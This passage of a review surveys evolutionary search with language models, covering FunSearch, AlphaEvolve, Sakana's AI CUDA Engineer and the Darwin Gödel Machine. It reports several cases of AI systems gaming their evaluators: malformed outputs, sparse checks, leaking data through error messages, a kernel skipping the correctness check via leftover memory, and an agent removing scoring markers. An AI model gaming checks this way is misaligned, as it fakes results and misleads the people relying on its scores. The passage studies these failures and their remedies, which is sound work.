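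The argument is plausible for fragile exploits, but it doesn't rule out sturdy ones. Evolution strategies produced both the Doom controller and the Q*bert player. The selection rule also matters. Chrabaszcz and colleagues kept the best 50 of 798 copies, so a high-scoring trick that worked for only about one copy in 16 could have filled all 50 places. They also found that some of their best networks were not robust to small changes in the game, so a network that tolerates noise in its weights may still depend on exact conditions in the game.

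### Drift in the weights

Another argument for the evolution strategy is that it stayed closer to the original model, as its low KL divergence in the table suggests. Two later studies complicate this. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared it with GRPO on two small models and four tasks. GRPO was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few points. When they kept training one model on Countdown with the evolution strategy, it stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its accuracy on an older test of common sense kept falling, eventually by about 10 per cent, whereas that accuracy stayed stable under GRPO.

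Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-weight model on four tasks in turn. The evolution strategy and GRPO were about equally accurate, but the evolution strategy moved the weights roughly 90 to 100 times as far. After the first task, its KL divergence on that task was lower than GRPO's, at 0.21 against 0.38, which agrees with Qiu and colleagues. But it changed behaviour more on other tasks. Training on mathematics shifted the model's chemistry answers by 0.62, compared with 0.01 for GRPO, though such figures varied a lot between runs. Over the four tasks, the evolution strategy's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while GRPO's rose to 78.3. On an instruction-following test, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

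Their explanation is that most of the movement is a random walk. Many directions in the space of weights hardly affect the score, and along those the update only adds up noise. The expected distance after T steps is then

α · √(d·T/N),

where d is the number of weights and N is the number of copies. With α = 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 steps and 30 copies, this gives 86.6. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3. After 400 steps the formula gives 173.2, and they measured 173.0. Almost all of the distance therefore had nothing to do with learning the task. The formula also implies that four times as many copies would halve the drift.

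The two studies show that a low KL divergence on the training task is weak evidence that the rest of the model is unchanged. They do not refute the claim about nonsense answers, because neither measured reward exploits.

A small calculation in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests that a better test would vary how often the model already produces the outputs that a flawed score overrates. The calculation does not involve evolution strategies. It compares methods that can shift a model's output probabilities freely with one that can adjust them only within limits, using a model with five possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31. When the score overrated two bad outputs that the model rarely produced, strong selection with the unrestricted methods drove the true reward down towards 0.10, while the limited method raised it to 0.60. The limited method also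 failed, with a true reward of 0.04, when the score overrated the model's most common output.

A trained language model almost never writes nonsense symbols, so they are like the rare outputs. A harder test for evolution strategies would use a reward that the model could exploit with ordinary answers, such as one that gives a higher score for agreeing with the user, whether or not the user is right.

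## Language models that evolve programs: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

An evolutionary search can also use a language model to write the mutations, without changing the model's weights. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, and its successor AlphaEvolve both evolve computer programs this way. They have found mathematical constructions better than any previously known. They have also made exploits easier to reach, because a language model can write in one edit a trick that random mutation would almost never produce.

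### What the language model changes

Traditional genetic programming changes programs at random, and most of the changes are useless. Someone also has to choose which kinds of change to allow, and the right choice depends on the problem. A language model has been trained on a lot of human code, so its edits usually resemble edits a programmer might try. It can also use a written description of the problem, hints from an expert and the results of earlier attempts.

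Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe FunSearch's loop:

1. Specify. A person writes the evaluator, a fixed program skeleton and a trivial first version of the one function that will evolve.
2. Choose parents. A database holds the working programs in separate populations called islands. FunSearch picks an island at random and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
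3. Build a prompt. The two functions go into the prompt in order of score, labelled version 0 and version 1, followed by the heading of an empty version 2.
4. Propose. The language model fills in version 2. It can combine ideas from both parents, so this step does the work of mutation and crossover together.
5. Score. The evaluator runs the new program. It discards programs that take too long, use too much memory or produce invalid output.
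6. Store. A working program joins its parents' island.

Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with the best program from a surviving island.

To choose parents, FunSearch first groups programs that have the same scores on every test input. It picks group i with probability

P(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ exp(s_j / T),

where s_i is the group's overall score and T is a temperature. If three groups score 10, 11 and 12, their chances at T = 1 are about 9, 24 and 67 per cent. At T = 0.5 they are about 2, 12 and 87 per cent. The temperature falls as an island fills up and periodically jumps back to its starting value, so the search alternates between concentrating on the best programs and exploring the others.

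AlphaEvolve keeps this basic loop but has much looser limits, as *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes. FunSearch evolves one Python function of up to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can evolve a whole file of several hundred lines in any language. FunSearch needs millions of samples from a small, fast model, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands from stronger ones. AlphaEvolve's evaluations can also run for hours.

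### Two circles in a square

Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, explains AlphaEvolve with a toy problem, which is to fit N circles of equal size into a square with sides of length 1 and make them as large as possible. A candidate program returns the centres of the circles. The evaluator then works out the largest radius they allow:

r = the smaller of (a) the shortest distance from any centre to a side and (b) half the distance between the two closest centres.

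With two circles, a run might go like this:

| Program | Centres | (a) | (b) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | (0.25, 0.5), (0.75, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| On the diagonal | (0.25, 0.25), (0.75, 0.75) | 0.25 | 0.354 | 0.25 |
| Closer together | (0.3, 0.3), (0.7, 0.7) | 0.3 | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| Search along the diagonal | about (0.293, 0.293), (0.707, 0.707) | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.293 |

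The second program scores no better than the first, but it makes the third possible. The fourth tries many positions along the diagonal rather than storing the answer, and returns the best arrangement it finds, which is also the best possible.

Georgiev and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve in this last way, which they call search mode. Each candidate is a program that searches from the best construction found so far, with a time limit of, say, 100 seconds. One slow call to the language model can then produce a program that quickly searches through millions of constructions.

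The formula for r doesn't check how many centres there are. A program that returns the single centre (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5 because no second circle limits the radius. The evaluator therefore has to reject malformed outputs before it computes a radius.

A harder version has become a standard benchmark. The goal is to place 26 circles, which may differ in size, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) gives the best human result as 2.6340 and AlphaEvolve's as 2.6358.

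### A larger cap set and a symmetry in the code

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line. Lines wrap round, so three different points are on a line if their coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 in every dimension. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would put three points on a line, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3). Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only up to six dimensions.

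FunSearch evolved a function that gives every point a priority. The fixed skeleton repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. As long as the skeleton runs as written, a poor function can produce a small cap set but not an invalid one. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known, although only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. The result is easy to check because any two points determine the third point on their line. For each of the 130,816 pairs, a checker only has to confirm that the third point isn't in the set, using whole-number arithmetic.

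Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions n. This growth rate, called the capacity, is the upper limit of c_n^(1/n), where c_n is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions. The best lower bounds come from admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found a 12-dimensional admissible set that raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

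Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the program. It treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and rotating the coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. The program was valid, but nobody had asked for this symmetry. When the researchers restricted the next searches to sets with the same symmetry, the space became small enough to search in up to 24 dimensions, and the bound rose to 2.2202. This was FunSearch's biggest gain on the bound and the largest improvement in 20 years, though it is still far from the upper bound of 2.756.

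FunSearch also evolved a rule for packing items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible. The usual "best fit" rule chooses the fullest bin that still has room. The evolved rule does this only if the item fits very tightly, and otherwise chooses a bin with more space, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will fill. On simulated data with 100,000 items, FunSearch's rule used 0.03 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79 per cent for best fit.

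### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve in May 2025 as a tool for both mathematics and practical computing. Its early results included improvements to matrix multiplication algorithms that, according to Ishibashi and colleagues, nobody had improved for over 50 years. Many of its other mathematical improvements were small, like the one for packing 26 circles.

Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known constructions in most cases, improved on them in several, and fell short in others. Mathematicians had already solved some of the problems, so matching the known solution was the best possible result there. Georgiev and colleagues accept that experts could probably have made some of the improvements with conventional methods.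 AlphaEvolve's advantage was that it could be applied to many problems, since each typically took no more than a few hours to set up.

Expert advice made a large difference. In one geometry problem, AlphaEvolve found only weak constructions until the researchers stated in the prompt what size was known to be possible, without explaining how to reach it. It then immediately found better constructions, and eventually some of that size. The researchers concluded in 2025 that AlphaEvolve was best at finding the right combination of standard ideas, and was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

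Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*, reports that Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026, after trials in areas such as logistics, chip design and genomics. Customers supply a starting algorithm and an evaluator to score candidates, so they are now responsible for the evaluator's quality.

Open-source counterparts include OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. Researchers build on them for particular problems. For example, *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses OpenEvolve to look for tables of zeros and ones that contain many ones but avoid certain patterns. Some newer systems, such as TTT-Discover, also train the language model on the problem while they search. Others replace the single call to a language model with an agent that can run experiments and debug its own code before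 it submits a candidate.

### Exploits of mathematical evaluators

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 11 mathematicians from outside Google who created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. It describes exploits as a frequent failure. Some programs returned an unexpected type of output that confused the evaluator. One defined a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length.

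The two-circle example shows how such a list could help. Suppose the evaluator now requires a list of length 2. A Python program can return a special list that reports a length of 2 but contains only one centre. The list passes the length check, the rest of the evaluator finds one circle in it, and the score is 0.5. The real case may have worked differently. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but that did not prevent this kind of exploit, because the evaluator has to handle whatever the candidate returns. Copying the output into an ordinary list before checking it would defeat this trick.

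Bäuerle and colleagues drew on interviews, messages and logs, and they judged the problem "frequent" without measuring its rate. They work at Google DeepMind, so they have little reason to exaggerate it. One mathematician said that promising runs often turned out to be cheating.

Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit flaws in the evaluation. Some evaluators tested a condition at only a limited number of points when it should have held everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function (x − 0.2)(x − 0.3) passes because it is zero at 0.2 and 0.3 and positive at the other test points, but it equals −0.0025 at 0.25. AlphaEvolve also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models in the set-up.

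Even error messages can pass information out of an evaluator. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes a system in which agents design experiments as well as programs, and reports an audit of 90 runs. When a program crashed, the system returned the error message to the language model. In one run, a program tested whether its own message would come back. Later programs compared about 150 packing rules on data they had generated themselves, then deliberately crashed with the rankings in the error message. In another run, a program used its last call in the official evaluation to send out its internal counters.

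Neither run obtained any hidden test data this way. In three analyses, the agents tried to reconstruct the hidden data from the scores, but the audit found no run that had succeeded. The programs got extra feedback rather than a false score, but the same channel could have leaked the test data, and the researchers later restricted what the evaluator returned.

### A memory saver that saved no memory

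A language model stores numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) in the text it is processing. This key-value cache can take up more memory than the model itself. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to evolve rules for discarding the least important tokens. They scored each rule by the model's accuracy on reading tests after the rule had shortened the cache.

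Suppose a text has 4,096 tokens and the rule must discard 88 per cent of them. The program ranks the tokens and should return only the top 491. In one long run, a mutation deleted the code that cuts the ranked list to the permitted length. The program then returned all 4,096 tokens and scored well because the model still had every token. As with the single circle in the square, the high score depended on a number that the evaluator did not check. The fitness function was misspecified, since it rewarded accuracy whether or not the program saved any memory.

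Poudel and colleagues fixed this by checking the output before scoring it. A program that ranks individual tokens must return exactly the permitted number of different positions, all within the text. A program that breaks this rule counts as invalid and gets no score.

Another failure came from a bug in OpenEvolve's code for applying mutations, not from the evaluator. OpenEvolve marks the part of a file that mutations may change, but the version the project used did not enforce the marks. In one run, a line of descendants altered the code around the permitted part and displaced a program that had come within about half a point of the project's best rule. Checking the output could not prevent this, because mutations could change code outside the program under test.

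The project still produced a useful rule. With 88 per cent of the cache discarded, the rule scored 84.6 on one model, while the best existing method tested scored 69.2.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Rounding is one source of false scores that exact arithmetic can remove. An evaluator that uses ordinary floating-point numbers usually allows a small tolerance, so that it doesn't reject a valid packing because of a rounding error. If two circles may overlap by one millionth, each of the 26 radii can grow by half a millionth, which adds 0.000013 to the total. That sounds harmless, but some of the best published results for this problem differ by only 0.00001. An exact checker can store the coordinates and radii as fractions and test whether

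(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)²,

which needs no square roots and no tolerance. The case for doing this is logical more than experimental. It removes one kind of error completely, but it would not notice a missing circle.

Bérczi also made his evaluators stricter when he used AlphaEvolve to reconstruct graphs (networks of points and links) from copies with one point removed. A program could have exploited the order in which the points were listed, so he shuffled the labels five times and counted only the worst result. A program that scores 1 on four shuffles and 0.4 on the fifth gets 0.4 rather than the average of 0.88.

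He also stopped comparing graphs by a quick numerical fingerprint, because different graphs can have the same one. A common fingerprint cannot distinguish a ring of six points from two separate triangles, since every point has two neighbours in both. The final programs passed exact comparisons on all 1,420 test graphs of one type and all 896 of another. This is good evidence that the programs solved the test cases, but it does not show which checks mattered most.

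Many flaws are visible before a run starts. AlphaEvolve's interface includes a critique agent, a language model that compares each new set-up with a list of known exploits. Users can also run a quick test and look at a picture of the result. Bäuerle and colleagues say the critique agent caught common exploits early, but new ones still often emerged during the runs. The mathematicians usually started with short experiments, checked the results and corrected the set-up before starting runs that lasted days.

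Ishibashi and colleagues instead screened candidates during the search. In their system, Vesper, a second language model reads every candidate and removes any that seems to exploit the evaluator before it can become a parent. They tested the screening on the 26 circles, with two runs for each setting and the same number of tokens in each run. In some settings, the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts.

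| Model writing the programs | Database | Share removed by screening | Best score with screening | Best valid score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that stronger models produce more exploits and that screening helps with such models. The first conclusion is plausible, though it rests on two models and one task. It has some support from the unscreened runs, where the stronger model reached scores above 10 billion while the weaker one's highest scores were all valid. The second conclusion doesn't fit the table, where screening never improved the best valid score and lowered it in three of the four comparisons. Screening uses tokens, so each screened run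 tested fewer candidates. The researchers did not measure how often the screening model was wrong, so it may also have removed some valid programs.

They had expected false scores to dominate the choice of parents and ruin the search, but the unscreened runs with the stronger model still found packings as good as any in the experiment. Screening kept false scores out of the reported results, though simple geometry could have caught the most extreme ones. The areas of the circles cannot add up to more than 1, so the sum of the 26 radii cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. A false score of 2.7 would be harder to spot because it is below this limit.

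A candidate can also mislead the model that inspects it. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills they required. The system rewarded variety, and the first model began adding comments that listed skills its simple code did not use. The second model copied those skills into its labels. The researchers solved the problem by removing the comments before labelling. Vesper's second model inspects the code itself, so the same precaution might improve its screening.

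Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee, but only for some results. One of the 67 problems concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The smaller the set, the better. In three dimensions, with p possible values for each coordinate, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for any prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5 that is 53 of the 125 points. Deep Think, another Google system, wrote a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This settles the matter for infinitely many primes, which no number of test cases could do. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked them by hand.

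### Evolution or repeated sampling?

Developers of evolutionary systems have removed parts of them to test whether evolution adds much to asking a strong language model for programs many times. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that choosing parents in proportion to their merit consistently beat both random search and always building on the best program. Always building on the best program improved results quickly at first and then stalled. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares its full method with a plain evolutionary loop and with repeatedly sending the same prompt. For packing 32 circles, only the full method beat AlphaEvolve's result. For 26 circles, the plain loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to match it.

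Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, spending $20 on each method per problem. One method takes independent samples from the model and keeps the best. The other generates programs in batches and puts randomly chosen earlier programs into each new prompt. It leaves out programs that failed to run but doesn't favour high scores, so it has almost no selection.

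| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Batches | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |

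Independent samples matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and batches did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so more runs could easily change some of these results. AlphaEvolve's figures are not directly comparable because it probably had a larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts.

Such knowledge can distort comparisons between systems that use different prompts, because readers may mistake a better prompt for a better search. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for 26 circles contains hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre. With the hints, it reached its published result in all three runs, but with a plain prompt it did so in one of three.

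The two sides may disagree partly because they used models of different strength. CodeEvolve's ablations used an open model with 30 billion weights, while Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the simple methods. If a model has a 1 in 200 chance of writing the winning program in one attempt, at least one of 500 independent samples will succeed about 92 per cent of the time, and evolution can hardly improve on that. But if the solution needs three separate ideas, each with a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in an attempt, finding all three at once takes about a million attempts. A search that keeps its progress needs only about 300, provided each idea raises the score on its own. A stronger model can solve more problems by independent sampling, so both sides could be right about the problems and models they tested.

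Putting more work into each candidate can help more than running more generations. In one comparison, OpenEvolve and Vesper used the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex, and the same number of tokens. OpenEvolve tested 1,510 programs and reached 2.541 on the 26-circle problem. Vesper, run without screening or its database, reached 2.636 after testing only 452 programs, each written by an agent that could run and debug its code. *The Little Scientist* (2026) compares many ways of organising such a search, and the best result from every controlled variant fell between 0.857 and 0.877 on its benchmark.

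How people formulate the problem can matter more than either. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound in one of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, and all three of their methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. In the work on cache rules, Poudel and colleagues similarly changed the information available to the programs twice, first when the search stalled and again when the evolved rule did badly at heavier compression. Their last starting program already scored about 91.2, and evolution added only 0.2.

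When scores are noisy, more search can favor programs that scored well by luck. Gideoni and colleagues studied searches for programs that call a language model several times to answer competition mathematics questions. These searches scored each program on just three passes through the questions. The winning programs did clearly worse on new questions, and none beat a simple majority vote among several answers. The drop on new questions is an example of regressional Goodhart. After ten passes, the programs that ShinkaEvolve had chosen were not clearly different from those that random sampling had chosen.

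## Evolved GPU code and self-modifying agents

In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolves faster code for graphics processors (GPUs). Outsiders soon showed some of its speed-ups were false, because the code had bypassed the correctness check. The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. In a side experiment, one of its agents got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code looked for.

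### How the system evolved kernels

A GPU kernel is a function that a GPU runs in many parallel threads, each handling a small part of the data. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for writing kernels. Most machine learning researchers rely on ready-made kernels from libraries such as PyTorch, and these kernels can be improved somewhat.

Suppose a program doubles a million numbers and then replaces the negative ones with zero. If each step has its own kernel, each kernel reads a million numbers from memory and writes a million back, for a total of four million transfers. A single kernel that does both steps needs only two million. Memory transfers often limit the speed of a GPU, so the combined kernel could take about half the time.

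Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, describe a system with four stages:

1. Convert. A language model rewrites a PyTorch operation as a plain function.
2. Translate. A model turns the function into a CUDA kernel. If the kernel fails to compile or gives wrong answers, the model tries again with a summary of the errors.
3. Optimise. In each generation, a group of language models proposes four new kernels. Their prompts contain up to five earlier correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and measurements of how those kernels use the GPU.
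4. Compose. The system looks up kernels for similar operations in an archive and adds them to the prompt.

The third stage resembles FunSearch's loop, with its own form of crossover. The system sorts earlier kernels into three groups of similar code, takes the fastest from each and prompts a model to combine their strengths.

The tasks came from KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch programs. It has 100 single operations (level 1), 100 short sequences of operations (level 2) and 50 complete neural networks (level 3). The evaluator compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's on random inputs, allowing for small rounding differences. It then timed both:

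speed-up = PyTorch's time / the kernel's time.

A kernel that takes 2 milliseconds where PyTorch takes 3 has a speed-up of 1.5. Wrong answers should disqualify a kernel, however fast it is. If the check misses wrong answers, the search is likely to select kernels that skip the work, because they will nearly always be the fastest.

### The announcement and the correction

Sakana claimed speed-ups as high as 10 to 100 times, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). The median speed-up in the company's paper was much smaller, at 1.34 times across all 250 tasks. Sakana's kernels matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of those tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those 186.

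Users of the social network X began testing the kernels within days. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found a subtle mistake in Sakana's code. He added that Sakana should have stopped to think when its two benchmark runs gave wildly different results.

Sakana credits a user called main_horse with helping to test the kernels and uncover the problem. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admits that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". The paper says this happened in "a small percentage of cases".

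This kind of exploit can occur because a GPU does not normally erase memory when a program releases it. Suppose an evaluator computes the right answer with PyTorch, saves a copy and releases the original block of memory. If the same block is then allocated for the kernel's output and the kernel writes nothing, the block still contains the right answer, and the kernel passes in almost no time. The timing is accurate and the rule is sensible, so this is an evaluator bug, like the one that gave full marks to programs that had deleted their answer files.

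Sakana said it had made its evaluation code more robust. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results pointed to gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level", which would be a speed-up of 1.1 to 2 times. By August 2026, Sakana had replaced the original claims on its announcement page with the abstract of a later paper on stricter benchmarking.

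### Testing the released kernels again

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (*EvoEngineer*, 2025) used KernelBench's public evaluation code to test the kernels that Sakana had released for the 100 single operations. They also rebuilt Sakana's system from its published description and ran it with the flaw fixed.

| Level 1 tasks | Sakana's reported results | Released kernels, tested again | Rebuilt system |
|---|---|---|---|
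| Median speed-up, all tasks | 1.13 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| Tasks where the kernel beat PyTorch | 63 | 22 | 49 |
| Median speed-up on those tasks | 1.52 | 1.66 | 2.94 |

A median of 0.82 means the middle kernel took 1/0.82, or about 1.22, times as long as PyTorch, so Sakana's released kernels slowed down most of these operations. The last row rises from 1.52 to 1.66 even though the kernels did worse overall, because it covers only the kernels that were faster than PyTorch, and there were far fewer of them.

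Some of the 41 kernels behind the fall from 63 to 22 may have been legitimate. Guo and colleagues label Sakana's figures "not comparable" because they came from a closed-source script. Sakana's paper also does not specify a CUDA version, which affects how fast PyTorch's own kernels run, so a difference in version could have erased a legitimate kernel's narrow lead.

The rebuilt system found real improvements once false ones no longer counted. Its median gain across all tasks was 10 per cent, at the bottom of Ha's range, but it beat PyTorch on nearly half of them, often by a wide margin. It may have done better than the released kernels because its prompts no longer included false winners as examples. Different language models could also have contributed.

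*EvoEngineer* is mainly about a rival method. Its summary reports a median speed-up of 2.72 and says that 69.8 per cent of the generated kernels were valid, but these figures come from different versions of the method running on different language models. The version with the 2.72 speed-up produced valid code 56.8 per cent of the time, and the version with the most valid code had a median speed-up of only 1.20. Both speed-ups are relative to a starting kernel written by a language model. Even when Guo and colleagues counted the best of three runs, between 26 and 37 of the 91 kernels were slower than PyTorch, depending on the version and model.

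### Benchmarks with easy shortcuts

KernelBench's tasks still had problems after the correctness check was fixed. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of Sakana's system on the 200 tasks in levels 1 and 2. The average speed-up was 3.13×, but it fell to 1.49× when they excluded the tasks they considered flawed.

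In some of these tasks, every output was close to zero. If every correct answer lies between −0.01 and 0.01, and the test allows errors of 0.01, a kernel that always returns zero will pass. In others, the output hardly depended on the input, or the PyTorch code was needlessly slow.

One kernel multiplied a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one 51 times as fast as the PyTorch code. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, so the multiplication only scales each row of the other matrix by one number. For two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the kernel's shortcut of scaling the rows takes a million multiplications, while the general method used by the PyTorch code takes a billion.

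Another kernel was 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its task was a long calculation with a softmax near the end. Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1:

share of x_i = e^(x_i) / Σ e^(x_j).

Here the list had only one entry, so its share was always 1 and the final output was the same for every input. The evolved kernel just wrote that constant. Its code still included the earlier steps, but nothing used their result, so a compiler could delete them.

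Lange and colleagues describe both kernels as cheating. That seems harsh, since both give the right answer for every input of the specified shape, and a good engineer would take the first shortcut too. They exploit only the benchmark, which was supposed to measure skill at writing GPU code. They also distort averages. If 3.13 is a simple mean over 200 tasks, these two kernels contribute (51 + 124)/200, or about 0.87.

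The corrected figure of 1.49 is also uncertain. The evaluation group METR had earlier found about 40 of KernelBench's tasks problematic, but Lange and colleagues list almost 90 in the first two levels alone. Most of these are listed only because a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged their PyTorch code inefficient.

The list also weakens some of the evidence in Sakana's first paper, because it includes four of the six tasks the paper used to test the parts of the system. One of the four produced the most impressive result for crossover, which raised the speed-up from 0.49 to 4.41. That task multiplies triangular matrices, where nearly half of the entries are zero, and its PyTorch code was judged inefficient.

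The replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several starting states and input shapes and measures its speed in more than one way. It also covers the backward pass, the calculation a neural network needs for training. Evolved kernels achieved speed-ups of up to 2.5 times on the forward pass and less on the backward pass.

The search still measured speed on one input shape at a time, and some kernels overfitted to it. Kernels for two simple operations lost performance on other shapes, while one for a larger block of a network kept its advantage. An overfitted kernel can be good for someone who always uses the tested shape, but its benchmark score would mislead everyone else.

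The newer system also had language models screen kernels before the slower tests on a GPU. On small test sets, the screening models judged 73 to 82 per cent of kernels correctly, depending on the type of error. On the forward pass, screening raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70 per cent to 80–85 per cent. These figures cover ordinary errors in compilation, memory use and arithmetic, so they are only weak evidence of how well the models would catch exploits.

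Evaluator bugs have continued to appear in other companies' tests. Wafer, a start-up that works on kernels written by language models, found a faulty kernel that requested more of the GPU's fast shared memory than was available. ROCm 6.4, AMD's GPU software, let it run anyway, and the kernel read whatever was at the addresses beyond the limit. Wafer now repeats each calculation and rejects a kernel if any bit of the output changes. This check catches errors that vary between runs but misses errors that are the same every time. It could also reject a correct kernel whose threads add numbers in a varying order, because rounding depends on the order.

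Language models can still write fast kernels. In May 2026, a University of Washington team won awards in three categories of a kernel-writing contest with 245 submissions. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents wrote every line of the kernels and that no human edited them.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent is a program that gives a language model tools for reading, running and editing code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) evolved coding agents by having them modify themselves. The agents changed the prompts, tools and procedures around the language model, but not the model itself.

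The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for almost any real system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. Its archive starts with one simple agent and grows as follows:

1. Choose a parent. The system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
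2. Propose. The parent's logs from earlier tasks go to a language model, which suggests one improvement.
3. Rewrite. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the change.
4. Score. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
5. Store. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

To save money, the system first tests each new agent on 10 tasks and gives it more only if it does well enough. A run of 80 new agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects, still took about two weeks.

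The score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On a sample of 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent, but the best agent scored only 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Part of the difference is probably regressional Goodhart, since the best agent may have been lucky on the sample. It solved 19 of the 50 tasks, while an agent with a true success rate of 30.7 per cent would solve about 15 on average.

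Many of the changes were ones a programmer might make. The first agent could only display or overwrite whole files. Its descendants could view particular lines, replace a specific piece of text, and make several attempts at a task before a language model picked the best. The SWE-bench improvements also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score rose from 19 to 59.5 per cent. The Polyglot improvements transferred less well. The Polyglot search had scored agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini, and with two Claude models the final agent was only about one percentage point better than the first. Much of the Polyglot gain may therefore have come from adapting the program to o3-mini.

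Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always modify the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
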